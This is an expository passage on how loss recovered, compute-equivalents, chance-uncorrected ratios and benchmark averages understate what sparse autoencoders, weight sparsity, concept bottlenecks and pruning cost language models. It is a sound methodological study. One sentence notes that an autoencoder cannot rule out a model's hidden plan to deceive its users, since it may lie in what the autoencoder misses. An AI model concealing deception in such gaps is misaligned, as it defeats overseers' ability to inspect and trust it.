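# How capability benchmarks hide what an interpretability constraint actually costs

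## Interpretability constraints and how their cost is usually measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions become good. People can learn very little from looking at the weights, so interpretability research tries to work out what the network computes. One branch of this research restricts the network to make its computation easier to follow. Such a restriction is called an interpretability constraint, and its capability cost is whatever the model can no longer do because of it, or can do only with more resources. Developers usually report that cost as a single figure, often a percentage of an ordinary model's score.

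### Why a trained network is hard to read

As text passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and in many layers each position on that list is a neuron. A neuron is easier to interpret if it stands for a single feature, meaning a recognizable property of the input such as French text or an open quotation mark. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, and that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Their favoured explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

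*Toy Models of Superposition* shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, using a network small enough to inspect completely. This network had only two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in a pentagon overlap, so whenever one feature is active, some of the others look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as features rarely occur together. Larger networks can store far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the paper,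 it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

Superposition gives a reason to expect some loss from interpretability constraints. If sharing dimensions lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, then a constraint that discourages sharing reduces how many features it can represent. In the toy network, the features lost are the least important ones, and losing them adds least to the average error.

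### Four kinds of constraint

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from those features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. To measure how much the autoencoder missed, they replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones while the model ran and checked how much worse the model's predictions got.

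Weight sparsity removes most of the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and the circuit for a simple behaviour can be small enough to draw. The circuit for closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

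A concept bottleneck forces a model's predictions through named variables. In the original design, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020), the model first predicts a list of human-specified concepts and then answers from those concepts alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a looser version built into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its library has over 33,000 named concepts, and a further channel carries whatever they do not cover.

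Modular models divide the network into parts. The usual form is the mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Designers hope each expert will have a recognizable job, but ordinary training does little to bring that about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard routers are designed to spread the load evenly, without regard to meaning. Designers who care about interpretability therefore simplify the experts, make them much smaller and more numerous, or tie the routing to a property such as task or language.

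Researchers apply a sparse autoencoder after training, which leaves the original model intact. Users still get the full model while researchers study a simplified copy, and a drop in the copy's performance shows how much of the computation the explanation leaves out. Researchers normally build weight sparsity, concept bottlenecks and modules into a model during training, so there is no fuller version and users get the reduced performance. The same percentage drop can therefore mean quite different things in the two settings.

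### Loss, accuracy and what to compare them with

The basic measure is loss, the cross-entropy on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77 nats. A constrained model that gives 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5 has a loss of 1.00. Researchers sometimes convert such a gap into training compute, by asking how much of it an ordinary model would need to do equally badly.

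Benchmark accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of test questions that a model gets right. A model with 150 correct answers out of 200 scores 75%. That figure means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. With four options per question, chance is 25%, or about 50 of the 200. The 20 hand-made coding tasks that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used to study their sparse models each have two possible continuations, so chance is 50%.

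The baseline is the unconstrained model that the constrained model is compared with. If the baseline scores 80% and the constrained model scores 72%, the constrained model reaches "90% of baseline". Madsen and colleagues similarly claim that Steerling-8B is within approximately 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models.

How much of that missing tenth is due to the constraint depends on what else differs between the models. In a matched comparison, both models have the same data, the same compute and equally careful tuning, so the constraint is the only difference. Suppose instead that the baseline that scored 80% had trained on four times as much text, and that an unconstrained model trained on the smaller amount scores 75%. The constraint then accounts for three of the eight missing points, and the difference in data accounts for the other five. If the constrained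 model had some advantage that the baseline lacked, the gap would understate the constraint's effect. Matched comparisons cost money because someone has to train the second model, and many published figures don't use them. Madsen and colleagues did train smaller models with and without the concept module at equal compute, which is much closer to a matched comparison than comparing against other developers' models.

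### Does a cost have to exist?

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of prior arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy would prove little by itself, but Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods also do about equally well on this problem.

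Rudin's explanation rests on the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. With finite data, many models with quite different inner workings often fit about equally well, and if the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains one that a person can read. In 2018 Rudin offered this partly as a conjecture. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues proposed a mechanism for why such sets are so often large. When outcomes are noisy, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample, and complex models overfit. The analyst sees poor test results and switches to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the candidates are close to the best.

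The opposing argument needs only one line. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the search. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a learner might choose, $\mathcal{H}_I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $R(h)$ the true error rate of model $h$. Because $\mathcal{H}_I$ is a part of $\mathcal{H}$,

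$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h).$$

The best interpretable model can tie with the best model overall but never beat it.

A learner may not find the best model available to it. With little data, it may pick one that fits accidents of the sample, and a smaller set of models contains fewer of these. Suppose the best model overall errs on 10% of cases and the best interpretable one on 12%. On a small sample, the unrestricted learner might end up at 16% and the restricted one at 14%, so the constraint helps. With ample data, both approach their best, and the restricted learner does worse by about two points. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a readable form can also be harder to search for, even where the best achievable scores are equal. Their example is a type of short logical formula that no known efficient method can reliably learn, although an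 efficient method exists if the learner may write the same rule in a longer and more obscure form.

The two sides contradict each other less than the word "myth" suggests. The inequality permits a tie, and Rudin describes when to expect a near tie. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the gap is on a given kind of data, and results are mixed even for data in tables. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested a model that predicts by adding up 15 simple bump-shaped functions, each of at most two input variables. On a diabetes dataset it scored 0.824 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.831 for a much freer two-variable model. That result alone would suggest that the constraint barely affects performance, but on bicycle rentals the constrained model's error was 66.0 against 49.4, a third higher.

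In a larger survey, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a fairly stable ranking for predicting quantities but none for yes-or-no classification. Because they compared interpretable methods only with one another, their results are more useful for choosing a method than for measuring what interpretability costs. They also criticize most earlier comparisons for relying on results aggregated over many datasets, which can obscure how a model behaves under particular conditions.

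Language is further from the problems Rudin usually works on. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, separates noisy problems, where the same input can lead to different outcomes, from problems where the input determines the answer. Predicting manhole fires in New York from old maintenance records was noisy, and her team found that complex methods had no benefit over plain logistic regression. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always contains a chair. She puts computer vision and language in this second group, notes that enormously complex networks dominate both, and acknowledges that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

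Next-token prediction falls partly into each group. Dozens of words could follow "She ordered a", but a Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. A constrained model might match an unconstrained one on open-ended tokens, where there is little more to know, and do worse on tokens that require an exact computation. This is a guess, and neither theory establishes it.

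The formal argument doesn't transfer cleanly to language models either. Dziugaite and colleagues analyse yes-or-no classification by a learner that always finds the lowest training error, and nobody trains a language model that way. Their reasoning does suggest that a constraint helps least when data are plentiful, and Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The models that Rudin calls simple are also small enough to fit on an index card, while any language model is far too large for that, even with 999 of every 1,000 weights set to zero.

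Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that when they held the total number of parameters fixed, zeroing more of the weights made their models easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Making the models larger improved this tradeoff between interpretability and prediction. Gao, Meng and colleagues still list as an open question when constraints such as sparsity, modularity or named concepts help learning and when they hinder it.

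Measurements of this kind usually produce a single number, which can hide differences between models, as the earlier three-token text shows. The constrained model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5, a modest decline from the baseline on the first and third. A model that gave them 0.5, 0.125 and 0.8 would have exactly the same loss, but it would match the baseline on the first and third tokens and be half as confident on the second. If the second token is the one that needed arithmetic, or a fact from ten pages earlier, the two models have lost very different skills. What can we infer about particular skills from one aggregate score?

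## How the choice of scale makes a large loss look small

The same measurement can look harmless or severe depending on the scale researchers use to report it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model scored 98.2% on a scale called loss recovered, a figure the paper gives in a footnote. The main text reports that the altered model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

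Both figures describe the same loss, but readers would assume that the autoencoder had missed almost nothing if they saw only the first, and a great deal if they saw only the second.

### How loss recovered works

Loss recovered requires a third model for comparison, one that researchers have deliberately destroyed. They usually make it by zero ablation, which means setting every activation at the chosen layer to zero. If $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the autoencoder in place and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss of the destroyed model, then

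$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that does no better than the zeros scores 0%. Researchers still use the formula. For example, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Pythia-70M, a small model.

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the model with the autoencoder has 3, and the destroyed model has 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or about 91%.

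Despite the high score, a loss of 3 is poor for a model that started at 2. Loss is an average of logarithms, so the extra nat means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) falls from 13.5% to 5%. The score stays high because the denominator is so large. Zeroing a whole layer's activations removes nearly all the information the network had computed about the text. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 the same probability would have a loss of ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, so a loss of 13 is worse than uniform guessing. Almost any model that still works as a language model will score well against that baseline. A model with a loss of 5, which typically gives the correct token a probability below 1%, would still score 73%. Gao and colleagues criticize zero ablation for this reason.

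The score also depends on the denominator. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the increase in loss by the original loss, so a score of zero means the loss has doubled. On that scale, the same increase from 2 to 3 scores 50%. Some researchers prefer to replace the activations with their average rather than with zeros, which does less damage and so gives a smaller denominator. If the loss after that replacement were 7, the autoencoder would score 80%. So 91%, 80% and 50% could all be correct scores for the same autoencoder, and a reader can't convert between them without knowing the original loss and the comparison model.

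People usually use loss recovered to rank one autoencoder design against another, and the choice of scale matters little for that. If both autoencoders sit at the same layer of the same model, they have the same denominator, and the one with the lower loss scores higher on any of these scales. But the percentage is misleading if someone reads it as the share of the model's ability that survives.

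### From a loss to an amount of compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale. They ask how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of what the original model used. This share is the compute-equivalent. Calculating it requires a scaling law, a curve fitted to a family of models that relates their loss to their training compute $C$. A common form is

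$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the part that more compute can reduce, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks. Let the original model have compute $C_0$, and let $f$ be the compute-equivalent of the altered model. By definition $L(C_0) = L_{\text{orig}}$ and $L(fC_0) = L_{\text{SAE}}$. Subtracting $L_\infty$ from each and dividing the first by the second cancels $A$ and $C_0$ and leaves $f^{\alpha}$, so

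$$f = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $L_\infty = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, and that the original model's loss is 2 and the destroyed model's is 13, as before. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.2 increases the reducible part from 0.5 to 0.7. Its compute-equivalent is $(0.5/0.7)^{6.67}$, or about 11%, and its loss recovered is 10.8/11, or 98.2%. These results are close to OpenAI's two figures, so those figures are compatible with each other.

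| Loss with autoencoder | Loss recovered | Score relative to original loss | Compute-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 53% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 90% | 11% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 75% | 1% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 50% | 0.07% |

The last column falls so fast because it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss slightly. On this curve, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 0.2 nats. Developers spend heavily on compute to remove those 0.2 nats, which take up less than 2% of a scale 11 nats wide.

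The same increase in loss also represents a larger drop in effective compute for a better model. On this curve, reaching a loss of 5.0 takes 36% of the compute needed to reach 4.5, while reaching 2.5 takes 1% of the compute needed to reach 2.0. As models improve, a fixed increase of half a nat therefore hides a larger drop, and so does a fixed score on loss recovered.

### From compute to time

A tenfold difference in compute is hard to picture, and one way to make it concrete is to convert it into time. Developers keep finding training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated these algorithmic gains by putting many benchmarks on a single scale, and their estimate is about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time needed to make up a factor of ten is

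$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.29 \text{ years},$$

or roughly 15 months. A developer whose model could run only with such an autoencoder in place would be about 15 months behind a competitor with the same compute and no autoencoder.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year, which gives 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold, which gives 30 months, although its primary estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements reduced loss by more at larger amounts of compute, so a yearly rate that holds for the largest models may be too high for small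 ones. The conversion therefore gives only a rough sense of size, between one and three years.

Converting the loss into time also makes more sense for a model that people would deploy, such as a weight-sparse model, than for GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, which nobody had to use. By published estimates, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones.

### What newer autoencoders report

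The GPT-4 figure is more than two years old, and it is hard to tell whether autoencoders have improved since, because the larger releases report their results in other units. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports the plain increase in loss and the fraction of variance unexplained. It also states that researchers have no consensus on what makes a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, and it lists how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. The tests used text of the same kind as the autoencoders' training text, so the results are weak evidence of how the autoencoders perform on unfamiliar text.

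The fraction of variance unexplained is the autoencoder's squared error in rebuilding the activations, divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. It doesn't measure how the error affects the model's predictions, so it can hide how much worse they get. McDougall and colleagues found that this fraction was roughly the same wherever in a layer they placed the autoencoder, but the increase in loss was consistently larger in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from one layer to the next.

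In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar mismatch in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained autoencoders that used about 80 or 160 features at a time. Using the larger number barely changed the share of variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's. A researcher who looked only at variance would conclude that the limit of about 80 did almost no harm.

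Variance is also a weak measure because a few activations in a language model can be enormously larger than the rest, and an autoencoder that rebuilds these well can score well overall while doing worse on everything else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore gives two figures for each of 44 released autoencoders, one for the total and one for the remaining content. Releases are also hard to compare because some developers filter out very large activations first, and the paper notes that Qwen Scope doesn't specify its exact threshold.

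Researchers who still use loss recovered report scores much like OpenAI's. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports values between 0.968 and 0.989 for one set of autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. The scores are close, but the worst autoencoder leaves 3.2% of the gap open and the best leaves 1.1%, about a third as much. Part of that difference comes from sparsity, because the worst used about 63 features at a time and the best about 87. In a closer comparison, two autoencoders used almost the same number of features, but one was trained on a hundred times as much data. It scored 0.989 against the other's 0.984, which means it left nearly a third less of the gap open.

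The clearest evidence of progress comes from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025), which leaves the autoencoder unchanged and adapts the language model to it. Low-rank adaptation freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, here to bring the model's predictions with the autoencoder closer to its predictions without it. Across many autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, this closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. In one experiment, the original 2-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.476. With an ordinary autoencoder inserted, the loss was 2.60 after 59 hours of training and did not get as low as 2.59, while the adapted version reached about 2.55. If the destroyed model had a loss of 13, the two scores would be 98.8% and 99.3% recovered, so removing 40% of the damage would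 again raise the score by half a percentage point.

The improvement probably comes from the later layers adjusting to slightly unfamiliar inputs rather than from restoring information the autoencoder discarded, since the adapted model still receives only what the autoencoder lets through. Adapting just the first layer after the autoencoder achieved 88% of the improvement, which fits this explanation. If it is right, part of the tenfold compute loss in GPT-4 may also come from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing features, in which case the compute-equivalent overstates how much the autoencoder failed to capture.

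All the figures so far concern one autoencoder at one layer. Researchers who want to trace a computation through the network need several at once, and the loss rises quickly as they are added. When Chen and colleagues inserted autoencoders into Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 2.60 with one, 3.55 with three, 7.83 with seven and 11.00 with fifteen, which is about what random guessing would give. After adaptation, these losses fell to 2.25, 2.45, 2.78 and 5.78. Imitating a computation may also raise the loss more than copying its result. In Google's earlier release, *Gemma Scope* (2024), autoencoders rebuilt the output of a layer's main processing block, while transcoders predicted that output from the block's input. With the same number of active features, the transcoders raised the loss more, though the paper lists implementation mistakes among the possible reasons.

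### Objections to the compute-equivalent

Interpretability researchers have debated these scales in online discussions. One estimated that most autoencoders leave a model with the equivalent of a tenth to a hundredth of its compute, or less, and complained that people outside the field don't realize this because papers report the damage on a linear scale. Others agreed that zero ablation produces misleadingly large numbers, but were less sure that the compute-equivalent measure should replace it.

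The right scaling curve can be hard to find in practice. OpenAI could fit one for GPT-4 because it had a series of smaller models with the same architecture and training setup. Researchers who work on someone else's model may have only a few sizes, and the result is sensitive to the fit. In the example above, the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.2 and the compute-equivalent was 11%. With the same rise, the compute-equivalent would be 30% if $L_\infty$ were 1.0 instead of 1.5, and 1% if it were 1.8. A real fit would change $\alpha$ as well, which would narrow that range somewhat. For this reason, one researcher in the debate preferred to report the plain increase in loss, which is easy to check and which anyone with a scaling curve can convert later.

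More seriously, two models with equal loss can have different skills, as in the earlier three-token example. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is weaker in the ways that smaller models usually are. GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted has had its full training but loses whatever the autoencoder misses, which could be a little of every skill or all of a rare one. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this unevenness in individual tokens. Their adaptation lowered the average loss, but predictions got worse for 37% of tokens. One participant in the online debate pointed out that a large model might lose most of its internal machinery and still predict common tokens fairly well, because a small part is enough for those. In that case, even the compute-equivalent would understate the damage.

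Other researchers question whether the loss matters for a tool used only for study. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page compares autoencoders to a microscope, and a biologist doesn't expect a microscope image to function as a cell. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. For that purpose, one real and surprising feature is valuable even if the autoencoder misses many others. A low loss also doesn't prove that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time could rebuild every activation perfectly and explain nothing, because it would have a separate feature for each activation.

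This objection is convincing for exploration. It is weaker when someone uses an autoencoder to show that a model does *not* contain something, such as a plan to deceive its users, because it might be in the part the autoencoder missed. Making the autoencoder bigger may not fully solve this. Gao and colleagues fit the reconstruction error substantially better when they allowed for some error that remains however large the autoencoder gets. They suggest that this remaining error could be unstructured noise, which would be harmless, or some other kind of structure.

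One participant in the debate asked whether anyone had run ordinary benchmarks on a model with an autoencoder inserted, since even the drops by category on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, could be informative. The reply was that people had done a little of this, but far less than the topic deserved. Another suggestion was that researchers talk to the degraded model for a while to find out how it had become worse.

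### Accuracy and the chance level

Chen and colleagues have since published some of the requested results, giving overall scores but no breakdown by subject. On MMLU, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters scored 49.3% on its own and 44.2% with an autoencoder inserted, or about 90% of its original score. This ratio is calculated without first subtracting the score expected from guessing, which is 25% because every MMLU question has four options.

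A simple model of test-taking shows how to correct for this. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the others, with a chance $c$ of being right each time. Its accuracy is

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

To compare a constrained model with its baseline, divide one $k$ by the other. The term $1-c$ cancels, which leaves above-chance retention:

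$$\frac{k_{\text{con}}}{k_{\text{base}}} = \frac{a_{\text{con}} - c}{a_{\text{base}} - c}.$$

For the smallest Gemma model this is (44.2 − 25) / (49.3 − 25), or 79%. The loss is therefore 21%, about twice the 10% loss calculated from the plain ratio.

| Gemma 2 model | MMLU alone | MMLU with autoencoder | Plain ratio | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 49.3% | 44.2% | 90% | 79% |
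| 9 billion | 70.0% | 64.2% | 92% | 87% |
| 27 billion | 72.1% | 70.9% | 98% | 97% |

The correction matters less as the baseline gets further from chance. It hardly matters for the largest model, whose loss on MMLU does look small. The same model lost more on HellaSwag, where it had to pick the most plausible of four continuations of a passage. Its score fell from 65.3% to 61.0%, so it kept 89% of its above-chance score.

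When scores are near chance, the plain ratio of the constrained model's score to the baseline's can become meaningless. If the baseline scores 30% on four-option questions and the constrained model scores 25%, the ratio is 83%, although the constrained model has lost all of the baseline's above-chance score. A constrained model that scores 72% against a baseline of 80% has a ratio of 90% however many options the questions have, but it keeps 85% of the baseline's above-chance score with four options and 73% with two. An average of plain ratios over several benchmarks mixes these cases together.

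Above-chance retention also has limits. It assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, but models often rule out some options without knowing the answer. The chance level can also be higher than it looks. If "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions on a yes-or-no test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 60%. Above-chance retention is also noisier than the plain ratio, because it divides by a smaller number. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error for the smallest Gemma model is about one percentage point on the plain ratio and two on above-chance retention.

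Plain ratios can be badly misleading, as a test of pruned models shows. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation library called AuditKIT and demonstrates it on three pruned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, using 100 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. The paper divides each version's score by that of the unpruned model. The version with 20% pruning retained 0.411 of the baseline's score, the one with 40% retained 0.726, and the one with 60% retained 0.630. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that increasing the pruning from 20% to 40% made the model much better.

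Arora and colleagues are cautious about this result. They ran each version only once, on models that a third party had pruned and perhaps retrained. They did not keep the baseline's absolute score, and they warn that it may have been near chance.

The ratios are enough to reconstruct the missing scores if each of the 100 questions was marked either right or wrong. The baseline must then have answered 73 correctly, because no other whole number up to 100 produces all three ratios. The versions with 20%, 40% and 60% pruning would have answered 30, 53 and 46 correctly. Guessing would get about 50 right, with a standard error of 5, so the 40% and 60% versions were indistinguishable from guessing. The 20% version did much worse, which suggests a problem with the form of its answers. The test accepted only replies that began with "yes" or "no" and cut them off after eight tokens, so a model that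 started with anything else would have failed even if it could have answered correctly. The 40% version seemed to retain 0.726 of the baseline's performance, but it retained only 3 of the baseline's 23 correct answers above chance, or 13%, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.

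## How averages over tasks hide concentrated losses: evidence from pruned models

Correcting a score for chance fixes the scale of a single test. But developers usually report a mean over several tests, which can stay high even if the model loses one of the skills tested.

### How a mean dilutes a loss

Suppose a developer runs $n$ tests, and on test $i$ the baseline scores $b_i$ and the constrained model $c_i$, both in percent. The mean then falls by

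$$\bar{b}-\bar{c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-c_i).$$

A score can fall by at most 100 points, so completely losing the skill that one test measures lowers the mean of $n$ tests by at most $100/n$ points. If the baseline scores 80% on each of ten tests, a model that scores zero on one and matches the baseline on the other nine has a mean of 72%, or "90% of baseline". A model that loses eight points on every test has the same mean.

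Multiple-choice tests hide even more of the loss, because a model that has lost the skill can still guess. If the lost test has four options, its score drops to 25% instead of zero, the mean is 74.5%, and the developer reports that the model kept 93% of its original mean score. If two of the other tests also rise by ten points each, the reported figure is 96%.

Averaging over more tests can hide a larger loss on any one of them, even though a longer list looks more thorough. When a mean over $n$ tests falls by $d$ points, one test may have fallen by $nd$ points, or by more if others rose. An eight-point drop in the mean could come from a 16-point drop on one of two tests, or an 80-point drop on one of ten. The same arithmetic applies within a benchmark, where each type of question counts in proportion to its number of questions.

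### The same network before and after

Pruned models offer a good way to test whether losses concentrate like this. Engineers can test the same network before and after removing weights or whole experts, so differences in developers' training data or tuning don't confuse the comparison.

Pruning is only a stand-in for an interpretability constraint. Engineers prune these models after training to make them more efficient, not easier to interpret. A pruned model also has little chance to adapt to the restriction, unlike a model that is sparse throughout training. Pruning studies can therefore show what an average can hide, but not how much a particular interpretability constraint reduces capability.

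Helcig and Alistarh (2026), in *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds*, pruned OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each layer. Their method searches for the set of experts whose removal changes the model's predictions least on a sample of text, and they did not retrain the model afterwards. With a quarter of the experts gone, the mean over eight benchmarks fell from 65.3% to 60.8%, which is 93% of the original. The separate scores look like this, with above-chance retention calculated as in the previous section:

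| Benchmark | Chance | Full model | Pruned by 25% | Plain ratio | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 93% | 86% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 75.8% | 69.8% | 92% | 88% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 76.8% | 71.3% | 93% | 79% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 80.6% | 71.1% | 88% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 90% | 81% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 97% | 94% |
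| RTE | 50% | 71.5% | 75.5% | 106% | 119% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 68.0% | 59.6% | 88% | 53% |

The score on WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence, fell 8.4 points, nearly half of its margin above chance. The score on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rose four points, which offsets almost half of the WinoGrande drop when the scores are averaged.

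That gain may well be luck, because the usual RTE evaluation set has only 277 questions and a rise of four points is about one standard error. WinoGrande has 1,267 questions, and the drop there is more than four standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

The size of the WinoGrande loss in the table is uncertain. Helcig and Alistarh ran their search for six different lengths of time, and the WinoGrande score ranged from 59.6% to 61.6%, so the pruned model kept somewhere from 53% to 64% of its margin over chance. The run with the best mean had the worst WinoGrande score. A competing pruning method had a lower mean, 58.1%, but scored 63.9% on WinoGrande and so kept 77% of the margin. Anyone choosing between the two methods by their means would have picked the one that did more damage to this skill.

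The same paper reports a far more extreme case in Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model built for programming, with 512 experts in each layer. Helcig and Alistarh again removed a quarter of the experts, using either general web text or programming exercises to choose which ones. With web text, the best version kept about 100% of the mean over the same eight benchmarks, but its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short working programs, fell from 74.4% to 6.1%. With programming exercises, the model kept all of its HumanEval score and 89% of the eight-benchmark mean.

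None of the eight benchmarks tests programming, so this average omitted the loss rather than diluting it. If HumanEval had been included as a ninth test, the mean would have been 89% of the original, and a programming model that can no longer program would still have been close to "90% of baseline".

Helcig and Alistarh suggest that the model's programming ability is concentrated in a small group of experts, which are easy to prune away when the sample text doesn't exercise them. This is evidence from one model, but if they are right, concentrated losses may be a particular risk in models that put separate skills in separate parts, as designers of interpretable modular models aim to do.

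### How common are uneven losses?

In a broader survey, *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed six open models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and ran more than 35 versions through ten benchmarks. They pruned some versions to half their weights and quantized others, which keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Losses were uneven in most versions. Broad exam knowledge held up better than knowledge of particular characters and roles, and scores on social reasoning tests fell most on hidden beliefs, intentions and sarcasm.

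Ning and colleagues measure retention as a plain ratio of scores, with no correction for chance. This inflates retention on multiple-choice tests relative to tests with no chance score, such as programming, and explains some of the unevenness between benchmarks.

One of their results also has a simpler explanation than the one they give. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, and it scores both single instructions and whole prompts, where the model must meet every instruction. Pruning two weights from every group of four in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the single-instruction score from 82% to 53% and the whole-prompt score from 75% to 39%. Ning and colleagues read this as a loss of coordination that goes beyond the loss of single skills. But IFEval has about one and a half instructions per prompt. If the model met or missed each one independently, the drop in the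 single-instruction score would by itself lower the whole-prompt score from about 74% to 37%, which is close to the measured drop. The loss is large, but a separate failure of coordination isn't needed to explain it.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

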